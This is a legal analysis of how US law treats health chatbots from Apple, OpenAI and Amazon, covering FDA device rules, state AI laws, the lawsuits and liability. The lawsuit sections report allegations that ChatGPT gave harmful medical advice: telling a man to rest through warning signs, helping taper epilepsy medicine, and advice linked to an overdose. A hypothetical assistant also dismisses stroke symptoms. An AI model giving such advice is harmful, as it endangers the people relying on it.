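The legal definition of a medical device, which appears in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" and products intended to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intention from a product's advertising, labels, design and distribution. A program that plots numbers on a chart isn't a device, but it can become one if its maker advertises it for detecting irregular heartbeats.

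In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. The exclusions are in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, and three of them matter most for health chatbots:

- **General wellness:** software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
- **Lab results:** software that stores or displays test results, with general background information, as long as its maker doesn't intend it to interpret them.
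- **Clinical decision support:** software that gives recommendations to health care professionals, under conditions described below.

The exclusions apply to each function separately, so one app can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. For example, Amazon's Health AI books appointments, and scheduling software for health care facilities has its own exclusion. The booking function could therefore stay unregulated even if the FDA regulated the assistant's advice about symptoms as a device.

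### Why doctors' software can lose its exemption with patients

Decision support software must meet four conditions to fall outside the definition of a medical device. It can't process medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as clinical studies or a patient's diagnoses. Its recommendations must go to a health care professional, who must be able to check the basis for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

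OpenEvidence built its service for doctors and links its answers to published papers. That helps with the last condition but may not be enough. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes the example of a program that ranks depression treatments for doctors using a database of studies. The FDA considers it a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to check the evidence and is more likely to trust the computer.

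In Apple's study, the answers go to the public. The statute exempts recommendations to "a health care professional", and the FDA limits that term to people with a licence, registration or certification to provide care. The FDA adds in its guidance that software recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The same answer could therefore be exempt when shown to a doctor but not when shown to a patient. This is a legal obstacle to Robert Wachter's idea that patients and doctors should use versions of the same tool.

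Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make Apple's app a device, because the app would still have to meet the basic definition of one. Apple could argue that the app explains published research and leaves recommendations to doctors. That argument is stronger when a participant asks how statins work than when they ask whether they should take them.

The personal data that doctors' software analyses can also affect whether it is exempt. The FDA treats glucose readings taken every 30 minutes as a pattern from a sensor, so software that analyses them doesn't qualify. It does allow the exemption for software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options to a doctor. Doctors' software that used HealthKit data could therefore keep or lose its exemption depending on which measurements it analysed.

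### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance documents on general wellness and decision support on 6 January, and reissued the decision support document with minor corrections on 29 January. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. They also noted that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the reissued decision support guidance lists it among the methods a program might use.

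The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. This policy doesn't cover chatbots for patients. The law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision wasn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

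The wellness revision is more relevant to Apple. Under the new policy, a wearable can estimate blood pressure or heart rate variability for wellness purposes if it meets conditions on safety, accuracy and advertising. When a reading is outside the usual range, the app may also suggest that seeing a professional could help. But it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend a treatment.

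It would be difficult to keep a health chatbot within those limits. The FDA allows some references to disease, such as a claim that exercise "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure", but a product that gives treatment guidance or diagnostic thresholds falls outside the policy. An assistant that only gave tips on sleep and exercise might qualify, but people also ask these assistants about chest pain and blood tests.

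### Three questions to a chatbot

No court or FDA decision described here classifies the three assistants, so the last column is an inference from the rules.

| Question | What the chatbot has to do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| What is LDL cholesterol? | Explain a term | Not a device |
| What does my LDL of 165 mean? | Interpret one person's result | Uncertain, and closer to a device if it recommends a test or treatment |
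| Is my chest pain an emergency? | Judge how urgently one person needs care | Probably a device function, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |

The answer to the cholesterol definition would be the same for everyone, as in a medical encyclopaedia. It doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

The second question comes from the invented patient whose LDL rose from 130 to 165. The lab-results exclusion lets an app show her both numbers and a general description of LDL. The exclusion no longer applies if the app tells her that her thyroid condition might have caused the increase, because that interprets her results. The wellness policy doesn't cover that answer either, because the question is about a disease risk and the answer would probably include a diagnostic threshold.

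The FDA's examples suggest a strict view of software that assesses chest pain. The agency considers software a medical device if it analyses signals from wearables to detect a heart attack, or if it uses heart-test reports and blood results to alert doctors to a possible heart attack. A chatbot that judges a patient's description of the pain has less data than either program and no doctor to check its conclusion.

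However, the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) lists apps that the agency may consider devices but doesn't intend to regulate for now. These include apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider, and questionnaires that recommend the right type of health care facility.

A chatbot's developer could claim the same treatment, since the chatbot does much the same job. But the FDA wrote this policy before ChatGPT existed. A developer can test every path through a short questionnaire, but not every way people might describe chest pain to a chatbot, which may answer the same description differently on another day. The FDA can also change its policy without Congress, so a company relying on it has less protection than one covered by a statutory exclusion.

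These rules may discourage clear warnings. Apple's suggestion that a participant follow up with a provider resembles the mild notification that the wellness policy permits. A warning such as "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance" would be more useful in an emergency, but it would also look more like a medical judgement.

### What a disclaimer can do

Apple says in a footnote to its announcement that its app isn't meant to diagnose or treat any condition, or to replace medical professionals' advice. OpenAI made a similar statement in January. Amazon's looser wording leaves room for Health AI to contribute to a One Medical clinician's diagnosis.

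This wording matters because whether a product is legally a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to diagnose heart disease, the FDA would have most of the evidence it needed to treat the chatbot as a medical device.

A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device, because the FDA also looks at its advertising, user interface and functions. OpenAI's January announcement listed explaining lab results and "interpreting data from wearables and wellness apps" among the tasks people need help with. Congress's exclusion for lab results and other device data doesn't cover software meant to "interpret" them. OpenAI could reply that explaining a result in plain language isn't a diagnosis, which would be reasonable for many results.

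Apple's and OpenAI's disclaimers also leave out part of the definition. They mention diagnosis and treatment, but software intended to prevent or mitigate disease can be a device too. An app that told the woman with high LDL how to avoid a heart attack would be giving advice on prevention. General advice to exercise could fit the FDA's wellness policy, but advice to start a statin couldn't.

### What the FDA has done since January

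The FDA's main step since then was to publish a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August. Generative AI is software that creates text, images or other content, and it includes chatbots. FDA (2026) says the paper is meant to gather views on testing and monitoring devices that use it. The agency says on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper isn't guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

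*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) would rank risk by how much the software does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong answer could cause. An explanation of LDL would rank low on both. Advice to stay at home with chest pain directs the user's actions and could be fatal if it is wrong. When Amazon's Health AI sends a prescription renewal request to a clinician, it acts under supervision, so the risk depends heavily on how carefully the clinician checks the request.

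The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run a device through benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge and safety. It would then check the device in conditions closer to real care, for example with actors playing patients or by running it in the background while doctors make the decisions. The second stage matters because the Oxford trial found that a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well people did with its help.

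Lenz explains that the FDA would evaluate the finished device that the user sees. For Apple, that would mean testing the reworded answer on the iPhone as well as OpenEvidence's original. The supplier of an underlying model could give the FDA confidential information about it, but the device's maker would still have to prove the device safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

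A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI. The same article describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's current purview. That matches how the FDA behaves, but it is harder to reconcile with the agency's own statement that software recommendations to patients meet the device definition. ChatGPT's health feature and Amazon's Health AI have a weaker argument for falling outside that definition than a general chatbot does, because the companies promote them specifically for health, whereas a general chatbot is sold for many uses, such as homework and travel planning.

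Patient and industry groups disagree about how broad the rules should be. The policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight even if their makers don't market them for health. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away.

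### Whether calling it a study helps Apple

An app can still be a medical device under federal law even if its maker calls it a study. The law exempts investigational devices from some of the usual requirements so that qualified researchers can test their safety and effectiveness. That exemption would be unnecessary if products being studied didn't count as devices.

For the exemption to apply, the U.S. Code requires the study's sponsor to submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB) and obtain participants' informed consent, with narrow exceptions. Under FDA regulations, a study that poses a significant risk needs the FDA's approval as well as the IRB's. A lower-risk study needs only the IRB's approval, but its sponsor must still keep records, monitor the study and avoid promoting the device as safe or effective.

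If Apple's app were a device, its risk level would be debatable. Explaining cholesterol is unlikely to hurt anyone, but wrongly reassuring someone with chest pain could. Apple would assess the risk first, the IRB would review that assessment, and the FDA could overrule them both. If Apple needed the FDA's approval, it could begin the study 30 days after applying unless the FDA objected.

The law also allows researchers to make modest improvements during a study without applying again. But a significant change in the device's design could require new approval, which Apple would need to consider if OpenEvidence replaced its AI model halfway through.

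Apple doesn't mention the FDA in its announcement. It may have concluded that the app isn't a device, or it may be treating the app as a low-risk investigational device, which wouldn't require an application to the FDA.

Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance*, a notice for researchers, explains that a project's aims, participants and measured outcomes help determine whether it is regulated device research. Apple's questions about trust and comprehension resemble ordinary research on how people use technology. A trial of whether the app gets people with heart attacks to hospital sooner would test a medical benefit, which would make the app look much more like a device.

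Apple has a legal reason not to run a randomised comparison of the app with people's usual sources, even though that would be the most useful research. If Apple measured decisions about diagnosis or urgent care, it would have a harder time arguing that the app had no medical purpose. It could randomise the wording of answers and measure how well people understand them with less legal risk.

Research status probably lowers Apple's risk in practice. The study limits enrolment, excludes anyone under 21 and requires consent, so the FDA has less reason to intervene than it would with a product open to everyone. Apple can also end a study more easily than it can withdraw a popular product. The FDA could still act if the app caused serious harm.

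Companies can also work openly with the FDA to test a device. The agency's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real use without first obtaining the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, according to MedTech Dive.

### When ethics review is voluntary

A private company doesn't always need IRB review to study people. The main federal research rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. The FDA has separate rules for research on the products it regulates. If Apple funds its own study and the app isn't a medical device, neither set of rules would normally require IRB review.

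Other rules could still apply. Maryland requires anyone who conducts human research in the state to follow the federal protections, regardless of who funds it. A national study run through people's phones would probably include Maryland residents, although Apple might dispute where the research takes place. A university whose staff help run the study may also require its own review.

Apple has good reasons to use an IRB even if it doesn't have to. Medical journals usually expect ethics approval before they publish research on people, and the research exemption in Washington State's privacy law can depend on independent review. An IRB could also raise questions a product team might miss, such as what happens when a participant mentions suicide overnight.

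Voluntary review gives participants less certainty than review under federal rules, which let the government inspect the IRB and act against researchers who ignore it. Without those rules, participants depend more on the company's promises and the consent form. OpenAI and Amazon tested their assistants on early users without describing the tests as research, so those users didn't have even a voluntary promise of independent review.

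### State rules on AI that poses as a clinician

Some states have started to regulate AI that imitates the doctors and nurses they license. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human professional. The ban covers a chatbot's behaviour as well as its advertising, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr. Lee" could break the law even if its medical advice was correct.

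AB 489 prohibits chatbots from posing as clinicians, but it doesn't require their advice to be good. If a chatbot told someone to ignore a heart attack, that alone wouldn't break the law. The law matters most for Amazon because Health AI users can move from an AI to a One Medical clinician in the same app, and Amazon has to make that change obvious.

Another California law, AB 3030, covers clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must disclose that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it. The law covers One Medical's clinics but wouldn't normally apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't run a clinic.

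Some states have stricter rules for mental health. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, but licensed therapists can still use it for tasks such as paperwork. Nevada bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

It is less clear whether a chatbot can practise medicine without a licence, since states wrote their licensing laws for people. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treatment. The division between state and federal power could also cause trouble for the FDA. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts have raised concerns about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

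The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed freeze on them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed national law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal AB 489, so California's rule stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

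### Why Europeans can't use the health features

OpenAI gave no reason for excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from its January waitlist. It did say that medical record connections worked only in the United States, which would have made the feature less useful elsewhere. Apple hasn't explained why its study is limited to the United States. Amazon's assistant depends on One Medical, whose clinicians practise there.

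Regulation may also be why OpenAI doesn't let Europeans connect their records to ChatGPT Health. In the European Union, software that counts as a medical device and provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs certification from an independent body. EU privacy law also sets strict conditions for using health data. But Europeans can still get medical advice by typing their symptoms into ordinary ChatGPT.

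## Who is liable when an answer causes harm

The FDA can act against a dangerous medical device, but it doesn't compensate the people the device injured, who usually have to sue under state law. Since May 2026, several people have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. Reports on these suits through late October describe no verdict, so it is still unclear when a chatbot's maker has to pay.

### A missed stroke

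Suppose a 60-year-old woman in California notices at 7 p.m. that her left hand is numb and her speech is slurred. She types this into a health assistant and adds that she has had a long day. It replies that she is probably tired and has a pinched nerve, and should see a doctor if she isn't better tomorrow. Her husband calls an ambulance at 7 the next morning. A clot has blocked an artery in her brain, and she never regains full use of her hand.

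If she used ChatGPT, she would sue OpenAI. If she used Health AI, she could sue Amazon, One Medical and any clinician who handled her case. In the Apple study, the obvious defendants are Apple and OpenEvidence. The table shows her main possible claims.

| Claim | What she has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care | It never tested vague descriptions of a stroke |
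| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, even if the company was careful | The assistant reassures users before asking about other stroke symptoms |
| Failure to warn | The company didn't warn adequately about a risk it knew or should have known of | A small notice mentions mistakes but not missed emergencies |
| Deceptive marketing | The company's claims were misleading | It advertised a level of safety that its tests didn't support |
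| Malpractice | A clinician's care fell below professional standards | A One Medical clinician read her messages and told her to wait |

For the negligence, product and malpractice claims, she must also prove that the failure caused her injury. A deceptive marketing claim is less useful to her, because California's unfair competition law lets individuals recover money they paid but not compensation for an injury.

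### The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

The closest real case is that of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, told him to stay in his recliner, and said his dizzy spells wouldn't be serious until he'd had at least eight to ten more. In July 2025, hours after ChatGPT dismissed a pain in his groin, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

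Three other suits concern medicines or drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes the case of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose. OpenAI responded that he used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT reassured him when he ignored his doctor, CBS News reported.

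| Case | Alleged harm | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Winters | Near-fatal blood clots after advice to rest | Filed in July 2026; grouped with other ChatGPT cases |
| Nelson | Fatal overdose after advice on combining drugs | Filed in May 2026; pending |
| Wan | Death after cutting down epilepsy medicine | Filed in late October 2026; pending |
| Rosenthal | Hospitalisation for mental health problems after advice on medicines | Reported in October 2026; pending |

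A San Francisco court is managing many of the suits against OpenAI together, including Winters's. The grouping began with twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and those mainly allege psychological harm. Grouping the cases lets one judge handle their shared questions, but it is not a ruling on their merits.

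Winters also argues that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. In California, a court can presume negligence if the defendant broke a safety law meant to prevent that kind of injury. One of the laws he cites, AB 489, bans AI from posing as a licensed clinician. It took effect in January 2026, more than five months after his injury, so that part of his claim looks weak. The ban on practising medicine without a licence is much older, but a court would have to decide whether it applies to a company whose software gives advice.

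Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and they list dangerous medical advice among the harms. Florida filed a similar suit in June. These cases could change how companies advertise health assistants, but a win for the states wouldn't normally compensate the woman in the example for her injury.

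### Why causation is the hard step

The woman first has to prove that the answer made her wait. OpenAI, Amazon or Apple could argue that she would have gone to bed anyway. The Oxford trial partly supports this argument, since people without a chatbot also underestimated how urgent their problems were. Her chat history could help her. If it shows that she asked whether to go to hospital and the assistant told her not to, it is easier to believe that she would otherwise have gone.

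She then has to prove that going to hospital sooner would have helped. Doctors generally have to give clot-dissolving drugs within 4.5 hours of a stroke. In pooled trials of one such drug, alteplase, about 33% of patients treated within three hours recovered with little or no disability, compared with 23% of those who didn't get it.

Those percentages are a problem for her. Of 100 untreated patients, 77 don't recover well, and she is one of them. Prompt treatment would have added about 10 good recoveries. If it harmed nobody who would otherwise have recovered, the chance that it would have saved her is:

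(33 − 23) / (100 − 23) ≈ 13%

A civil claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. Surgically removing a clot works better for blockages in large arteries, but a similar calculation from the main trials gives a probability of only about a quarter. The claimant's own brain scans might show that she had a much better chance than average. The calculation also leaves out patients who would have improved without recovering fully, so she might do better by claiming only for the extra disability.

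Some states let patients claim damages for a lost chance of recovery even when that chance was below 50%. Washington's courts have allowed this in malpractice cases, while California's have refused. If a court valued a patient's injury at $3 million and found that a delay in care had reduced her chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, it might award $300,000. It is unclear whether Washington's courts would apply this rule to a software company.

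Winters may find this step easier. He says his doctors blamed the clots on his immobility, so the advice allegedly helped cause his illness, whereas the woman in the stroke case was already ill when she asked. Wan's parents also allege a fairly direct connection. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reported that ChatGPT helped her reduce her dose from 400 milligrams towards zero, and doctors said this could trigger seizures.

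### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful. This rule traditionally covers physical goods and not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service, the woman would lose her strict liability claim but could still sue for negligence.

Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. Two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopaedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A chatbot's maker could make the same argument about its medical answers. But a chatbot, unlike an encyclopaedia, writes its advice for one person and can ask that person questions.

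The most important chatbot ruling so far came in May 2025, in a Florida case over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reported that the judge allowed product claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The ruling covered defects in the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. It came before trial and doesn't bind other courts. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, settled with five families in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

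The woman would therefore do better to challenge the assistant's design than a single false sentence. She could argue that it should ask when the numbness began, or tell anyone with sudden slurred speech to call an ambulance. Winters similarly alleges that OpenAI could end harmful conversations automatically, and did so for copyright requests, but not for medical emergencies.

Companies still contest the theory. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google argued in another case in May 2026 that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing answers. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March for designing addictive features, but a negligence verdict doesn't establish that software is a product.

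### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for content others provide. If the woman had read the same bad advice in a forum post, the law would probably protect the forum's owner. But ChatGPT's answer came from OpenAI's own software. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* notes this difference between the chatbot suits and typical social media cases.

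OpenAI could reply that its model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's prompt. That would be hard to argue because Section 230 doesn't protect content that a company helped to create, even "in part". Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Their view may influence judges but doesn't bind them.

No ruling described here settles who is liable. ArentFox Schiff says the judge in the Character.AI case rejected a Section 230 defence, but Character.AI doesn't appear to have raised one in its motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design instead of content. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) predicts that this strategy will spread to cases about other licensed professions.

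Apple might have a better Section 230 argument than OpenAI because it gets its answers from another company, OpenEvidence, but Apple rewords them. If OpenEvidence's answer included a warning to call an ambulance and Apple's software removed it, Apple would struggle to argue that someone else had provided the text.

### Other defences

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. The woman still has to prove her case, and the company can still dispute causation or argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

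The company could also argue that she was partly at fault. If a jury valued her losses at $3 million but found her 20% responsible for ignoring a warning to check the answer with a doctor, she would receive $2.4 million. Such warnings may have less effect if the assistant's tone contradicts them. Winters alleges that ChatGPT's disclaimers became rarer the longer he used it, until only a small notice about possible mistakes remained.

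Free speech is another possible defence. The judge in the Character.AI case wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the victim's widow disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Medical advice to one person differs from a conversation with a would-be attacker, so a ruling in the shooting suit might not settle the stroke case.

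### User terms and consent forms

Consumer terms can prevent a case from reaching a jury. OpenAI's 2025 US terms sent most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days. They also capped damages at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past year. Courts generally enforce arbitration clauses but are less willing to enforce caps on damages for serious injuries.

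Amazon dropped mandatory arbitration from its general US terms in 2021 and sent disputes to courts in Washington State instead. One Medical's terms may set different rules for its clinicians' care. The woman could also challenge a waiver under state law. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a research hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

Research participants may have stronger protection. The federal Common Rule and the FDA's research rules both prohibit consent forms that make participants give up their legal rights or release the study's sponsor from liability for negligence. It is unclear whether either applies to Apple's study. If neither does, state law would determine whether a waiver in Apple's consent form is enforceable.

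The federal ban doesn't mention arbitration, so it is less clear whether a consent form could require it. If the research involves more than minimal risk, the form must also say whether injured participants will get treatment or compensation, but the rules don't require the sponsor to pay.

### How study records could help either side

If Apple faced a negligence claim, study records of independent review, regular safety checks and prompt corrections would help it show that it took care. OpenAI and Amazon can use their own test results in the same way, but a written study plan also records what the company promised to monitor.

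The same records could hurt Apple. Suppose 40 participants complained in the second month that the app had told them to wait when they needed urgent care. If Apple changed nothing and the woman had her stroke in the sixth month, her lawyers could argue that Apple knew about the danger. In California, conscious disregard for people's safety can also justify punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

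Running a study doesn't clearly reduce Apple's liability. With fewer people enrolled, fewer could be hurt, but detailed monitoring creates more evidence about each participant. Apple hasn't said that liability influenced its decision to run a study. It calls research "the most thoughtful way to understand" how people use health AI.

### What Amazon's clinicians change

A clinician on a video call might have noticed the woman's slurred speech, which a chatbot can't detect from a typed message. Amazon's clinicians are therefore a valuable safeguard if Health AI passes the case to them, but they can't help if it tells her to rest and never suggests a visit.

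If a One Medical clinician speaks to her and misses the stroke, she has a malpractice claim. Courts have long experience with these claims, and she wouldn't need to prove that software is a product. In 2026, California limits malpractice damages for pain and suffering to $470,000 in cases that don't involve a death, but it doesn't limit damages for medical costs or lost earnings. A product claim against Amazon might avoid the limit but would raise the unsettled questions about chatbots.

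She might have a claim against One Medical even if no clinician spoke to her. The law firm ArentFox Schiff argues that health care organisations have a duty to supervise the AI tools they authorise, and that clinicians who approve AI assessments without using their own judgement risk negligence claims. Courts may define the duty more narrowly.

The woman's lawyers could also cite Amazon's requirement, reported by Fierce Healthcare, that Health AI at least match clinicians on safety-critical decisions, and ask why the tool then missed common signs of a stroke. Amazon could answer that good clinicians miss strokes too.

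### Apple or OpenEvidence

In the Apple study, responsibility would depend largely on where the mistake happened. If the advice to rest was in OpenEvidence's original answer, OpenEvidence would be an obvious defendant, and the woman could also blame Apple for choosing the system and failing to catch the error. If the original answer included advice to call an ambulance and Apple's rewording removed it, Apple would be mainly responsible. If both versions were poor because the safety filter missed her symptoms, she would need to find out which company ran the filter.

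The woman would have little time to secure the evidence. Her husband calls the ambulance 12 hours after she asks her question, and OpenEvidence reportedly deletes its original answer within 24 hours. After that, Apple might hold the only copy, if it kept one.

OpenEvidence couldn't argue, as it might in its ordinary business, that a doctor should have checked the answer. The Character.AI case suggests that a partner may be sued even if it doesn't offer the product itself. Tech Justice Law, which helped represent Setzer's mother, says she sufficiently alleged that Google had given Character.AI significant assistance and knew about the dangers. That allowed the claim to continue but didn't prove it. OpenEvidence's role in Apple's study is more direct than Google's role in that case, because OpenEvidence supplies the medical answers.

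AB 316 would stop Apple and OpenEvidence from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but each could still blame the other. Suppose a California jury found both negligent, with Apple 60% responsible and OpenEvidence 40%, and awarded $2 million for medical costs and lost earnings and $1 million for pain and suffering. The woman could collect the full $2 million from either company. For pain and suffering, Apple would owe only $600,000 and OpenEvidence $400,000. If she won on strict product liability instead, California courts would generally let her collect the whole amount from any company that helped supply the defective product.

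Apple and OpenEvidence may have agreed in advance which of them would pay for a successful claim. Apple doesn't describe their contract in its announcement. Such an agreement could require one company to reimburse the other, but it couldn't take away the woman's right to sue both.

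## What Apple could build after the study

Apple says the findings should guide the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry", but it has announced no product or date. Technopolis News wrote that Apple wants to study how people use the answers before deciding "what, if anything, to ship". That is the outlet's interpretation, but it fits what Apple has done before. Some of its health studies led to features, at least one apparently didn't, and Apple reportedly abandoned an AI health coach earlier this year.

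### The Apple Heart Study

Apple's best-known study, the Apple Heart Study, tested software that was close to release. The study, which Apple began with Stanford University in November 2017, looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The Apple Watch checked the wearer's pulse from time to time and sent a notification if five of six successive checks looked irregular.

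The researchers enrolled 419,297 people in about eight months. Only 2,161 (0.52%) received a notification. Those people could have a video call with a study doctor, who could send them an ECG patch, a sensor worn on the chest that records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week. The researchers got usable recordings from 450 people, about a fifth of those notified.

The patch found atrial fibrillation in 34% of the 450. The other notifications may still have been right, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and the patch arrived days or weeks later. A fairer test covers the 86 people who received another notification while wearing the patch. In 72 of them (84%), the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time. Hardly anyone without a notification wore a patch, so the study couldn't show how many cases the watch missed.

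The FDA authorised the notification feature on 11 September 2018, before the study ended. Apple had submitted early results from 226 participants who had worn the patch. Of the 57 who received another notification while wearing it, 45 (79%) had atrial fibrillation at that moment. Apple released the feature in December 2018, and the researchers published the full results in November 2019.

Apple (2019) later said the study had provided "validation" for the feature. Apple has already built a working app for the chatbot study, too. That study should run until at least November 2027, but Apple showed in 2018 that it doesn't always wait for a study to finish, and it could use early results to release something sooner.

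### What came of the other studies

In 2019, Apple announced three longer studies on women's health, hearing, and heart health and movement. In the Heart and Movement Study, researchers aimed to learn how signals such as walking pace relate to falls and hospital stays. Apple (2026) used data from that study to develop a readiness score that rates how prepared a watch wearer's body is for the day on a scale of 0 to 10. According to Apple, the women's health study improved the iPhone's predictions of periods and fertile days.

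The Apple Health Study, which began in February 2025, is much broader. Apple runs it with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and it covers subjects from sleep and hearing to mental health and ageing. Apple (2025) stated that the study would help identify insights "for future product development", which refers to products more directly than the chatbot announcement did. According to the American Hospital Association's *3 Takeaways about Apple's New Mental and Physical Health Study*, Apple expects the study to take at least five years to have its full impact, so it is too early to judge the study by its features.

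The Hearing Study's contribution is harder to identify. Apple's recruitment page mentions 400 million hours of sound exposure data but doesn't name a feature that came from the study. The American Hospital Association cites the AirPods hearing test as an example of how Apple's earlier studies affected its products. But the test plays tones at different volumes, as audiologists have done for decades, so Apple may not have needed the study to create it.

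An asthma study appears to have produced less. In 2020, Apple announced work with the University of California, Irvine, and the insurer Anthem on whether watch data such as blood oxygen could help people manage asthma. Apple's long list of new health features in September 2026 had nothing for asthma.

| Study | Related feature | Possible check on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | Irregular rhythm notification | An ECG recorded at the same time |
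| Women's Health Study | Better cycle predictions | The day the next period starts |
| Heart and Movement Study | Readiness score | No single measurement |
| Hearing Study | Possibly the AirPods hearing test | A hearing test in a clinic |
| Asthma study | None apparent | None needed |

Apple also used research data to develop a notification for possible high blood pressure, which the FDA cleared in September 2025. It trained the software on data from studies with more than 100,000 participants, then tested it on more than 2,000 people. Apple has promised not to train AI models on data from the new study, but it can still use the results to choose a supplier, rewrite a health chatbot's instructions or redesign the screen.

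### Why medical advice is harder to test than a heart rhythm

An ECG can show whether a watch is right when it reports atrial fibrillation, but no single test can check an answer to "Should I worry about my back pain?" Good doctors may disagree about the answer, and it may depend on something the person didn't mention. Even a correct answer may not help if the person misunderstands it.

Apple would therefore need several tests, and their results could conflict. Suppose a simpler wording raises the share of people who understand an answer from 60% to 80%, but removes an important warning from one answer in 500. In 100,000 conversations, 20,000 more people would understand the answer, and 200 would miss a warning. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the warnings were about. Apple would have to decide in advance how much risk it would accept.

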